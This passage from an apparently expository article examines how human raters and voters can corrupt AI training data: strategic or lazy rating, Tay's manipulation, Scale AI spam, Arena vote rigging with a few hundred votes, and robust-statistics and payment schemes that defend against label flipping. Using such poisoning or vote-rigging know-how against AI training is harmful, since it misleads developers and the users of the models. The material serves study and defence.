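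*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) came closer to separating strategic choices from those based on conviction. In its three experiments, the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants would later propose splits to the AI they had trained. If it had learned to accept $2, they could offer $2 and keep $8. A participant who wanted to earn as much as possible should therefore have accepted every offer, which would have earned more money immediately and trained the AI to accept low offers later.

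Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI relied more on intuition than on calculating their own gain. This partly supports the skeptics, since people who overlook such a simple manipulation are unlikely to attempt the one in the Borda example, where raters lie about B and C to help A. But it also makes the skeptics' payoff test less reassuring, because raters who don't calculate their gain may misreport even when it isn't in their interest.

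Some participants in the 2024 study may have steered the AI on principle, wanting it to reject stingy proposals even at their own expense. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, gave WashU a simpler explanation, that "they may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

Participants' behavior after the training ended also fits poorly with deliberate steering. In the 2024 study, Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from the new choices. Those who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers more often. A person who was misreporting only to change the AI would have stopped. The researchers think the behavior had become a habit, but the training may instead have changed people's sincere opinions about which offers were acceptable.

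Habit would make steering harder to detect. A developer might look for steering by comparing a person's ratings in training with their ratings when nothing depends on the results. If the person keeps rating as they did in training out of habit, the two sets will look alike even though both differ from how the person originally behaved.

Most people don't seem to engage with the fact that an AI is learning from them. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) let some participants choose whether to allow training and whether to read about how an AI would use their data. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on detailed notices as on brief ones, and both kinds changed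 their behavior by a similar amount.

Curious readers may have differed from the others to begin with, so reading may not explain the whole gap in the first experiment. Even so, the result suggests that companies can tell millions of users about training without millions trying to influence it. The minority who pay attention could still matter, because their ratings would lean in a direction that the majority's don't. For example, a few thousand deliberate thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot might all favor the same change, while the rest reflect people's ordinary reactions.

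### One trainer, two trainers or a hundred

Raters who train a chatbot know that many other people are involved, whereas participants in the ultimatum game had no reason to think that anyone else was diluting their influence on the AI. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) tested how this affects people's behavior. Their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), gives the details.

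The researchers paired students anonymously and had one student in each pair choose between two ways of dividing money between them, over 30 rounds. A standard machine-learning program learned from these choices and then made a 31st. The researchers paid the pair for the program's choice and for only one of the 30 human choices, so the program's choice counted about as much toward their payment as all the human choices together.

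All the deciders knew they were training the program, but their influence over it varied. Some supplied all its training data. Some supplied half, and one other person supplied the rest. Others supplied 1 percent, and 99 earlier participants supplied the rest. The table covers the rounds in which the two people's interests conflicted.

| Share of training data | Whose payment the program affected | Deciders | Selfish choices |
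|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Their own pair's | 34 | 66% |
| 100% | Another pair's | 30 | 69% |
| 50% | Both pairs' | 34 | 80% |
| 1% | Their own pair's | 29 | 80% |

People who supplied only part of the data made more selfish choices. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that responsibility mattered more than money. People who share the training with others can tell themselves that the outcome isn't really up to them. They might also have tried to take more money during the first 30 rounds because they had less influence over the 31st choice. But people who trained a program for another pair had no influence over their own 31st payment, and they were about as generous as people who did.

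This agrees with one of Treiman's results. In both sets of experiments, people treated an AI much the same whether they or only others would encounter it, as long as they thought they were training it themselves.

In this experiment, reducing a person's responsibility from sole to half raised selfish choices by 14 percentage points. Reducing it further to 1 percent made no difference, although this cut the person's influence by a factor of 50 and the payoff test treats those two levels of influence very differently. Having even one other trainer was enough to produce the whole change. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an expert on a panel of ten might feel no more responsible for the model than a contractor in a pool of 10,000, despite having a thousand times the influence.

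The experiment supports the skeptics' doubts about raters who would risk their jobs to help millions of strangers. Sharing the job of training an AI seems to weaken concern for others, so such raters may be rarer in large pools than among people who train an AI alone. Self-interest increased instead. In paid rating work, self-interest usually means finishing faster or earning more, so the same result is a reason to expect more gaming for pay.

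Klockmann and colleagues report that diffuse responsibility among trainers produced models that favored selfish decisions. Averaging over 100 trainers doesn't remove the extra selfishness, because it shifts their decisions in the same direction. A larger pool can therefore protect against one manipulator while introducing a bias that no individual intended.

Each group had only about 30 deciders, and the statistical evidence is moderate. If influence made no difference, a gap as large as the one between full influence and 1 percent would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. No group made the same choices without training anything, so the study can't show whether people were unusually kind when they had full influence or unusually selfish when they didn't. The deciders were also dividing real money with a partner, whereas a contractor comparing two recipes has no similar opportunity to gain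 at someone else's expense.

### Listeners who train their own recommendations

Music and video services also learn from their users' behavior, but each user mainly affects their own recommendations. Someone who enjoys a children's song with their daughter might skip it when alone so that the service doesn't fill their playlist with similar songs. They have nearly complete influence over their recommendations, they get the benefit, and nobody will punish them, so the payoff test predicts that this behavior is common.

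In an online experiment and a survey, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found evidence that people strategically adapt their behavior to what they believe about the algorithm when they expect better recommendations in return. Survey participants described doing this on the services they use every day. Some wanted to help the algorithm learn about them, while others wanted to hide information from it.

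Only some of this behavior is misreporting. Listeners who know that the service tracks them may carefully rate more songs to teach it their taste, which gives it better data, or skip songs they like, which gives it a false signal. The study shows that ordinary people can think about what an algorithm will learn when the result affects them directly and soon. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer rarely affects the person who clicks it so visibly, unless the company uses it to personalize that user's answers.

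### Votes on public leaderboards

Votes on Arena produce a more public result, a ranking that AI companies use in their marketing. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena, the company that runs the site, counts more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models and says each vote has shaped "real-world AI performance and development". Votes change the ranking directly but affect models only indirectly, as developers try to build models that voters will prefer.

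Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model up the Chatbot Arena ranking. They used a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid disturbing the real ranking. With the most efficient approach they tried, hundreds of added votes were enough to improve a model's position. In one demonstration, a model rose 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes would have moved it up only one.

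Five hundred votes would be 0.03 percent of that dataset. At one minute per vote, a person could cast them in a little over eight hours. That is very little effort for a company that expects customers or investors to notice a better ranking. Min and colleagues note that a cruder approach could take more than 10,000 votes to gain a single place. The size of the threat therefore depends heavily on how sophisticated the manipulator is.

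A simulation can't show how many dishonest votes would get past the checks on Arena's live site today. Min and colleagues told Arena about the problem in September 2024 and tested several defenses. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a separate simulation in which roughly a thousand votes could manipulate a poorly protected leaderboard. The researchers who ran it then worked with Arena on measures such as login requirements and limits on how quickly people can vote.

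Rankings can be fragile without any manipulation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports research in which removing 0.003 percent of the ratings, which would be about 50 votes in a set of 1.7 million, changed which model came first. MT-bench was the one exception among the platforms studied, and there the researchers had to remove 2.74 percent. A manipulator can't delete other people's votes, but the result shows how close the leading models can be.

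People who don't care about AI can also have a reason to vote dishonestly, because traders on prediction markets can buy contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on March 31* lists a 2025 contract that depended on which company led the Arena ranking at noon on a set date. The contract attracted 2,210 traders and $936,000 in trading volume, which counts money changing hands, so the profit available to any one trader was much smaller.

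A trader only has to improve the odds. If someone holds contracts that will pay $10,000 if a company comes first, and dishonest votes raise the company's chance from 20 to 70 percent, the contracts are worth $5,000 more on average. The trader doesn't need to know anyone at the company or care how its models behave. Castle, which has a commercial interest in warning about bots, found a similar contract on which company will have the best model at the end of 2026. Castle doesn't report a proven case of traders manipulating Arena.

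Castle's closest example is a song that a burst of streams briefly pushed to first place on Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026. A prediction market that paid out based on the chart had given the song about a 2.5 percent chance of reaching number one that month. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it considered artificial and moved the song down to fourth, but a trader manipulating the chart would have needed the streams to count only until the market settled. Nobody has publicly proved that traders were responsible, and Castle found no sign that the singer was involved.

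If a trader manipulates votes to win a bet on a model ranking, the false ranking would usually matter less to a developer than to the trader. A developer who collects votes for months and checks them before training can discard suspicious ones after the bet is over. But a company that trains on recent votes without waiting could train on the manipulated ones, even though the trader had no interest in changing its model.

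### Tay

The best-known case of users deliberately corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations with the public. Treiman and colleagues recount that users intentionally trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic. Tay began posting offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

The users who manipulated Tay did not need a financial motive. They apparently enjoyed provoking a large company's chatbot in public, and they could see the results almost immediately. Their behavior shows that people will steer a model when doing so is free, visible and entertaining.

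The Tay case is weaker evidence about current methods. Tay learned from what people said to it, while RLHF uses comparisons between answers, which a developer can inspect before training on them. Raters also can't usually watch the model change. The case is still relevant to people who click on chatbot answers or vote on Arena, because they, like Tay's users, have open access and face no penalty.

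### Spam in paid work

Paid raters have less freedom, but reports describe widespread dishonesty among them too. In 2025, shortly after Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for about $14 billion, Inc. magazine published an account based on Scale AI's internal documents. Landymore summarizes the account in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The documents concern Bulba Experts, a program in which contractors with specialist knowledge were supposed to help train Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024.

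The documents describe contributors who submitted gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told Inc. that many people without the required degrees were accepted, that spammers often got paid, and that some returned after the company removed them. A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one team. Supervisors resorted to software that tries to detect AI-written text, and some memos recommended excluding people from entire countries, including Egypt and Kenya.

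A Scale AI spokesperson called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had "clear safeguards in place" to remove spam before customers received the work. Both accounts could be partly right, since spam can overwhelm a team without all of it reaching Google. The article doesn't show how much bad data, if any, Google trained on.

These contractors acted strategically by working out how little the company would accept, but they did so for pay and not to influence the model. If Scale AI had paid them and thrown the work away, a spammer would still have got what they wanted, while a rater trying to promote a cryptocurrency would have failed.

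Gibberish is easy to recognize and tends to weaken the useful signal without pushing it towards a chosen goal. AI-written answers are harder to classify. If hundreds of contractors copy from the same chatbot, their work will share its errors and habits, so gaming for pay can produce systematic bias. The developer would also be paying people for judgments it could have bought for less from the chatbot.

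Besides the Scale AI case, contractors on ChatGPT training projects lost their jobs for using AI, according to a 404 Media report relayed by IBTimes Australia. Neither incident shows how common the practice is among raters, because companies catch the people who leave obvious traces. A count based on detection software would depend on how often the software mistakes human writing for AI writing.

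*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a more controlled study, found much less corner-cutting. People checked labels that an AI had suggested, and reporting an error meant more work. They showed only a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected to save effort, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The contrast with Scale AI suggests that cheating varies greatly with how a company recruits and supervises its raters, so neither example can be used to estimate cheating across the industry.

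The same study found a bias unrelated to pay. People with more favorable attitudes to AI let more of its mistakes through, probably because they trusted it more, although over half the participants hadn't filled in the attitude questionnaire. A developer who hires AI enthusiasts to check AI suggestions may therefore get labels that favor the AI, even if the raters are all trying to do a good job.

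### Whether a steering rater would come to light

The accounts of spam and dismissals describe people who wanted money or less work. None describes a paid rater who set out to change a model with false ratings and succeeded. The closest case is the contractor in the IBTimes Australia article who sometimes chose the worst output on purpose, but resentment or boredom could explain that just as well as an intention to change the model.

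The lack of a public case is weak evidence against steering, because most cases would probably stay private. A case would become public only if the company noticed the rater, concluded that the wrong labels were deliberate and told somebody outside. For example, if the company noticed 5 percent of steering raters, recognized the motive in half of those cases and disclosed one in ten of the cases it recognized, 1 steering rater in 400 would become publicly known.

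| Paid raters who steer | Chance that none becomes public |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% |

The percentages are invented, but if they were right, a lack of disclosed cases would be good evidence against there being thousands of steering raters and almost no evidence against there being a hundred. If companies disclosed nothing, a lack of disclosed cases would be compatible with any number.

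Company records may also fail to show why raters misreport. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes what Business Insider found in Scale AI project files that anyone with the link could open. Spreadsheets labeled individual contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and other files listed people whom the company had "mistakenly banned". The "cheating" label doesn't separate raters who tried to steer the model from those who pasted in a chatbot's answers. A manipulator who lied on one subject and worked well on everything else might even have been labeled "high quality".

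The leak also weakens the idea that raters can't find out whom they are working for. At least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google were open to view, some still with Google's branding. They explained what its Bard chatbot was bad at and how contractors should address the problems. A rater who wanted to influence Bard could have learned from them which model the work was for and which weaknesses Google was trying to fix. Some files were also open to editing, so an intruder could have affected many raters' work at once, though Ticong doesn't report that anyone did. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

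Asking a rater about a suspicious label may not help much. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested raters for choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice when the option they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. The raters did not detect the swaps. A company that asks why someone picked answer B might therefore hear a sincere defense from a person who originally picked A. If honest raters will defend choices they never made, the company can learn very little from a dishonest rater's plausible explanation.

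Tests of the finished reward model could also miss the problem. In the same study, reward models trained on unreliable labels showed no visible change in standard performance measures, although those labels were unstable and not aimed at a particular goal. To catch lies about investment advice, a developer would have to test that subject specifically and know what good advice looks like without relying on the suspected raters.

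Gaming for pay is easier to discover than lone manipulation because many people do it and it leaves obvious traces, such as gibberish or identical answers. Colleagues of former spammers also had little reason to protect them. A lone manipulator doesn't have to tell anyone, and telling someone would usually spoil the plan. The exceptions are people who want an audience, as many of Tay's users apparently did, or who want credit for protesting against the company.

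The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against organized campaigns than against lone manipulators, because everyone a sponsor approaches could report the offer. A campaign large enough to move a general-purpose model through a pool of 10,000 raters would involve far more than 100 people and would probably leave messages and payment records. But a specialist on a small panel could manipulate ratings without accomplices, and the public record would look much the same whether or not anyone had done so.

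## Handling bad ratings with robust statistics

A developer often can't tell why a rater gave a false label. One response is to limit how much any small share of bad labels can change the model, whether they come from fatigue, spam or coordinated manipulation. Robust statistics offers methods whose results stay close to the truth when part of the data is wrong.

These methods still need an assumption about the errors. Some assume that errors are random and occur at a known rate, while others allow errors of any kind but only in a limited share of the data.

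### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows that raters reverse 20 percent of labels at random, but not which ones, the developer can change the training penalty so that the errors cancel out on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly to favor the answers raters chose, without a separate reward model. The same correction works for reward models.

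If ε is the error rate, the corrected penalty for a label is

[(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the reverse label] / (1 − 2ε)

At a 20 percent error rate, the divisor is 0.6, so the recorded label gets a weight of 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and its reverse gets −0.2/0.6, or −1/3. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the penalty was 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. The corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If the right label is A, the developer records A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as the original penalty for an error-free label.

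The correction gives every label more influence on the model, including the wrong ones, without fixing any individual label. It relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. At an error rate of 50 percent, the divisor is zero because the labels contain no information to recover.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a small language model that completed film reviews. A separate program scored how positive each review was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers reversed 40 percent of the training labels at random. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88. The corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. Conservative DPO, an older method that gives the reverse label a positive weight instead of a negative one, scored 0.83.

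These conditions were ideal because the errors were random and the researchers had chosen the error rate. The vote among 10,000 raters shows what happens without those conditions. If a reward model learns only from votes between A and B, correcting for an error rate of ε changes a recorded share q for A to (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

| Honest share for A | Errors | Recorded share | Share after correction |
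|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 random | 58% | 60% |
| 60% | 1,000 moved from A to B | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 300 moved from A to B | 49% | 48.9% |

The developer uses the true error rate in every row, which is 10 percent in the first two and 3 percent in the last. The correction fully restores a lead that random errors have shrunk, but it leaves a false tie unchanged and slightly widens B's false lead in the last row. On a single question, the formula can move a result further from 50 percent but cannot change which answer is ahead.

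### Treating some labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid assuming a single error rate. They assume instead that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and a few are outliers, possibly deliberate ones. Each label gets its own adjustment, δ:

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + δ)))

Here g is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. For an ordinary label, δ is zero. For a label that the model finds very surprising, a positive δ explains the surprise, so the scores don't have to. Training adds a penalty of λ × δ to keep these adjustments rare, and the best value for each label is

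δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0)

In effect, λ caps the pull that one label can have on the scores. In the Bradley–Terry example, the vote for B had a pull of 0.73, which would fall to 0.5 if λ were 0.5. With the same λ, the pull of a label to which the model gave a 1 percent chance would fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

The researchers prove that the learned scores approach the true ones if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. The proof doesn't apply if a constant 5 percent of labels are wrong, however many labels the developer buys.

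They also trained simulated robots on comparisons between movements and reversed the labels on the pairs with the clearest difference in quality. The table shows performance as a fraction of what the robot achieved when it trained on the true scores.

| Robot | Labels reversed | Ordinary training | Outlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ant | 6% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 6% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
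| HalfCheetah | about 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ant | about 25% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | about 25% | 0.08 | 0.16 |

When a quarter of the labels were reversed, which is more than a few outliers, the outlier method beat ordinary training, but all three robots still performed badly. The method also helped on real language data to which no errors had been added. An AI judge preferred its dialogue answers to the starting model's 64 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary DPO.

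### Limiting the damage from any small share

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) makes the weakest assumption about the errors. In its model, an attacker who sees the whole dataset can change up to a fraction ε of it in any way, including the answers as well as the labels, and the developer knows only ε.

The developer fits a reward model, drops the fraction ε of labels that the model fits worst, and refits it to the rest. The developer repeats these steps until the fit stops improving much. If the data cover every relevant feature of the answers well, the resulting reward model is good enough to train on. Otherwise, the developer collects all the reward models that fit the data almost as well and trains the final model to score as high as possible under the least favorable of them. This pessimism keeps training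 from favoring a high score that may depend on a few false labels.

The researchers prove limits on how far the result can fall short of the best possible model. With good coverage, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the corrupted share, ε. With weaker coverage, it shrinks in proportion to the square root or fourth root of ε. Cutting the corrupted share from 4 percent to 1 percent would reduce the limit to about a quarter of its former size with good coverage, but only to about a half or 71 percent with weaker coverage. Coverage is weakest where a subject has few labels, which is also where a small expert panel would have the most influence. The proofs assume that scores are weighted sums of known features, and Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

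Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) apply a similar idea to DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The developer calculates in advance how far reversing each label would shift the training step. This shift depends on how different the two answers are, so the developer doesn't need to know which labels are false. The developer then discards the K comparisons with the largest possible shift, where K is the maximum number of labels an attacker could have reversed.

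Discarding data can also cause error. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 100. The 100 largest effects average 3 units, and the next largest is 1. The paper's general formula limits the error from lost data to 0.04 and the error from the lies that remain to 0.01, for a total of 0.05. If the developer discarded nothing, the same 100 lies could cause an error of at most 0.03. Trimming therefore reduces the worst-case error here only if the discarded comparisons are similar enough to the rest that losing them causes less error than the formula allows. In experiments on three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the false labels were concentrated on the comparisons it removed.

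### When the error rate is unknown

All these methods require the developer to choose a number that reflects how much bad data they expect. Three estimates for the same public dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, differ widely. Bukharin and colleagues' method treated 1.2 percent of the labels as outliers. Chowdhury and colleagues tried error rates from 10 to 40 percent and got the best results with 10. The software that Pan and colleagues used flagged 39 percent. These numbers don't measure exactly the same thing, but the choice between them greatly affects the loss correction. At 10 percent, the correction gives the recorded label a weight of 1.13 and its reverse a weight of −0.13. At 39 percent, the weights are 2.77 and −1.77.

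An error rate that is correct on average can be wrong for a particular subject. If the developer corrects for 20 percent errors everywhere, but 60 percent of the labels about cryptocurrency are false, the formula makes those labels count as if 67 percent were false. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the error rate vary from one comparison to the next, and points out that conservative DPO does not account for these differences.

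Recent experiments also suggest that applying one correction to the whole dataset isn't enough. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly reversed 10 to 30 percent of the labels in a safety dataset. Performance declined more slowly with Robust DPO, but still dropped noticeably at the higher reversal rates. Methods that adjust for individual comparisons did better.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a reliability for each comparison while training the model, from 0 for a reversed label to 1 for a sound one. Their model's win rate didn't fall as the share of reversed labels rose from 10 to 30 percent. The model even beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels, perhaps because those contained mistakes too. Their proof that the method finds the true preferences assumes that its first estimate already points in the right direction.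 The first estimate can still do so when errors are random, but a bias shared by most raters could point it the wrong way.

Pan and colleagues' filter leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar answers. On HelpSteer, it also had a lower average squared error than a standard loss correction (0.063 against 0.080). It worked best when the share of data it left out roughly matched the share of wrong labels, so the developer still needs a good estimate of how many labels are wrong.

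### A few trusted ratings and an unreliable crowd

If most raters are unreliable, their labels alone can't show whom to believe. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a pool of 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. The best methods stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35 percent of the pool, while weighted majority voting deteriorated quickly.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show how a requester who wants to pick out the best items from a large collection can cope with a mostly dishonest crowd by personally rating a small number of items. An unknown fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the rest can lie and conspire as they please.

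Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If 20 percent of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The requester rates some randomly chosen items and sees which group's ratings match. Two raters may not have rated any of the same items, so the algorithm finds the groups by filling in the missing ratings from patterns in the whole dataset. It also limits how many items each rater can place among the best, so a spammer can't gain influence by rating half the items highly.

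The requester's own ratings are essential when α is below one half, because conspirators could copy the reliable raters' pattern of answers but attach it to different items. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and no one could tell them apart without an outside judgment.

The number of ratings the requester needs doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. If the requester wants the best fraction β of the items and will accept an average quality up to t below the ideal, the number grows roughly as 1/(βt²). With β and t both at 0.1, this comes to 1,000, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. Each rater's workload is much larger. It grows as 1/(βα³t⁴), which is 12.5 million ratings if α is 0.2. Steinhardt and colleagues think this is probably more than necessary, but a developer can't use their proof to set a practical number of ratings. The proof is more useful for showing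 that a small trusted sample can settle a dispute between large groups of raters.

The guarantee covers average quality, so it gives little protection against someone like the cryptocurrency owner, who lies about only one subject, unless the trusted sample includes enough investment questions.

### Shared errors and honest minorities

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that reliable raters make independent mistakes. If most raters prefer long answers even when these are wrong, their mistakes aren't independent, and a filter that removes unusual labels can make the bias worse. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 raters choose a long, wrong answer and 4,000 choose a short, correct one. A developer who drops the 10 percent of labels that agree least with the rest will remove 1,000 labels for the correct answer, raising the wrong answer's share from 60 to 67 percent.

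Robust methods also suppress honest disagreement. If 20 percent of raters prefer answer B and the developer trims 20 percent of the labels, the model may learn that everyone prefers A. Capping labels has a milder effect. With λ at 0.5, a reward model trained on a genuine split of 73 to 27 would predict about 82 to 18.

The raters who lose influence may have relevant experience. In the PluriHarms study, for example, victims of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, which a filter could treat as mistakes. This matters most when the raters' job is to decide how a model should behave, because their disagreement is then part of the result the developer asked for.

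Standard tests of robust methods can hide this loss. Bukharin and colleagues asked Claude 3 whether it agreed with the labels, and it agreed less often with those their method had flagged as outliers. We would expect this if the flagged labels were mistakes, but also if they were sincere minority opinions. Pan and colleagues measured accuracy against each dataset's original labels, so a model that ignored dissenting raters could score well if few of their labels were in the test set.

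A developer could reduce the risk by checking whether particular groups of raters agree on the flagged labels before discarding them. But colluding raters would also agree with each other, so someone would still have to judge whether the group had good reasons for its ratings.

### Lies on close questions

Outlier methods look for labels that are improbable under the model. If raters split 52 to 48, a vote for either answer is about as probable as the other, so these methods can't distinguish a false vote from an honest one. Luo and colleagues' proof has a similar limit, since it guarantees identification of reversed labels only when the difference between the answers exceeds a certain margin.

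A few false votes matter most on questions where raters are closely divided. A method that allows for 5 percent bad data would not necessarily flag the 2 percent or so of false votes that could overturn a 52 percent majority.

Trusted ratings help when a question has a factual answer that an expert can check, but they are much less efficient for questions of taste or values. To distinguish 52 percent support from an even split with reasonable confidence, a developer would need about 2,500 trusted people, who could then replace the original raters.

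### Strategic raters

Supporters of robust statistics can reply that a worst-case guarantee also covers strategic raters, as long as their false labels stay within the share of bad data the method can handle.

Robust methods can also deter some raters from lying. If one cut a rater's influence by four-fifths, the $1 million threshold in the earlier payoff test would rise to $5 million. But this does little to deter ordinary users, because they have no job to lose.

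*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats strategic raters as a separate problem from the corrupted data that Mandal's and Bukharin's methods address. Loss correction and trimming reduce the effect of dishonest ratings, but they don't make honesty a rater's best strategy. Some robust tools, such as the median, can do both under certain conditions.

The remaining reward matters because the guarantee assumes a limit on the number of false labels, and raters' incentives help determine that number. Suppose a developer consults 1,000 people and uses a method that tolerates 5 percent bad data. An organized group that learns this can recruit 100 participants instead of 50, and the guarantee no longer applies even though the method works as designed.

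## Paying and checking raters so that honesty is worthwhile

A company can try to stop raters from producing false labels instead of only limiting the harm those labels do. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues argue that developers can do little about bad labels once they arrive, because the mistakes are hard to find in so much data. They suggest checking raters' work as it comes in and paying more for good work.

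Paying and checking raters is suited to deterring laziness and fraud, because the people responsible want money. It is less clearly suited to deterring attempts to steer the model, because a rater who cares about the finished model may accept lower pay to change it.

### Bonuses for consistent answers

A company can compare a rater's choices with an expert's, or show the rater some comparisons twice and see whether the choices match. Liu and colleagues describe both checks with the same formula, in which η is again the rater's attentiveness:

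P(match) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how much the check reveals.

With expert checks, c depends on how much careful people disagree. If a careful rater and the expert each have a 70 percent chance of preferring answer A on a typical pair, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. With repeated comparisons, c depends only on how often careful raters contradict themselves. Liu and colleagues mostly assume that this happens 1 percent of the time, which makes c 0.98.

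| Check | Matches by a coin flipper | Matches by a rater who is careful 80% of the time | Matches by a fully careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| Repeated comparison | 50% | 89% | 99% |

The weaker check needs a larger bonus. Suppose careful work costs a rater $100 a week in extra effort, and the company pays in proportion to the share of matches. With expert checks, care raises that share by only 8 percentage points, so the company has to pay at least $1,250 more for all matches than for none. With repeated comparisons, $204 is enough. The larger bonus also makes pay depend more on luck. If the company checks 50 comparisons a week, a careful rater's pay would typically vary by about $87 with expert checks and $3 with repeated comparisons. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the company would have to offer more on average to keep them.

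One percent is probably optimistic, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often gave noticeably different scores to nearly identical items. But choosing between two answers may be easier than scoring a single answer out of 100. In this example, repeated comparisons would still reveal more than expert checks even if careful raters repeated their own choices only 80 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues also compare paying for each match with paying a single bonus to raters who reach a set number of matches. They measure how much worse off the company is under each contract than it would be if it could see a rater's effort directly. When the company pays for each match, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and they prove that no contract does better as n grows. They support these results with mathematics and simulations but did not run a trial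 with paid raters.

### Questions with known answers

Companies can also include "golden questions", whose answers they already know, and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. In their later paper on this method, Liu and colleagues explain why these questions should have certain answers and look like ordinary ones. If careful people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show whether a rater was careful. If raters can recognize the golden questions, they will put effort into only those.

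To find such questions, the researchers used a reward model to pick the comparisons it was most certain about. On most of the six datasets, the model's choice matched the existing label in more than 90 percent of the most certain tenth of comparisons. They recommend having experts check the selection and using between a few tens and a hundred questions, since raters can exploit a small set.

Adding golden questions to a test helps less than one might expect, because raters adjust to the test. Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent and a careful rater gets 90 percent of golden questions right. With 20 questions, the rater has about a 4 percent chance of failing through bad luck. With 100 questions, the chance is less than 0.1 percent. In ordinary statistical testing, the risk of a mistake keeps falling exponentially as questions are added, because the thing being tested doesn't respond to the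 test. But a rater who is almost sure to pass has a reason to put in less effort. At 86 percent accuracy, the rater would still fail the 100-question test less than 4 percent of the time.

To keep the rater at 90 percent, the company has to move the pass mark closer to 90, which again lets a rater miss the bonus through bad luck. Liu and colleagues prove that with the best possible bonus of this kind, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. This variance is roughly the chance that a rater working as hard as the company wants misses the bonus. Going from 100 questions to 400 therefore cuts that chance by about 56 percent. The gap between the company's results and the ideal shrinks at the same rate. Paying for each correct answer would close the gap faster, but Liu and colleagues note that it gives the company less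 control over how much effort a rater chooses.

They tested the two criteria on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking golden questions. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction, such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus." Anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

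| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, if the participant passed | If the participant failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better raters from worse ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the other questions. On seven comparisons, 11 points is less than one extra mistake per person. With 45 people in each half, the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. The researchers also chose comparisons with fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well golden questions predict accuracy on harder ones.

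### Whether bonuses improve the work

Everyone in the Prolific experiment could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the money made anyone more careful. In a more direct test, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that bonuses for accuracy did not raise raters' overall accuracy in judging whether AI-written statements were factually correct. *Bias in the Loop* similarly found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well people checked AI-suggested labels.

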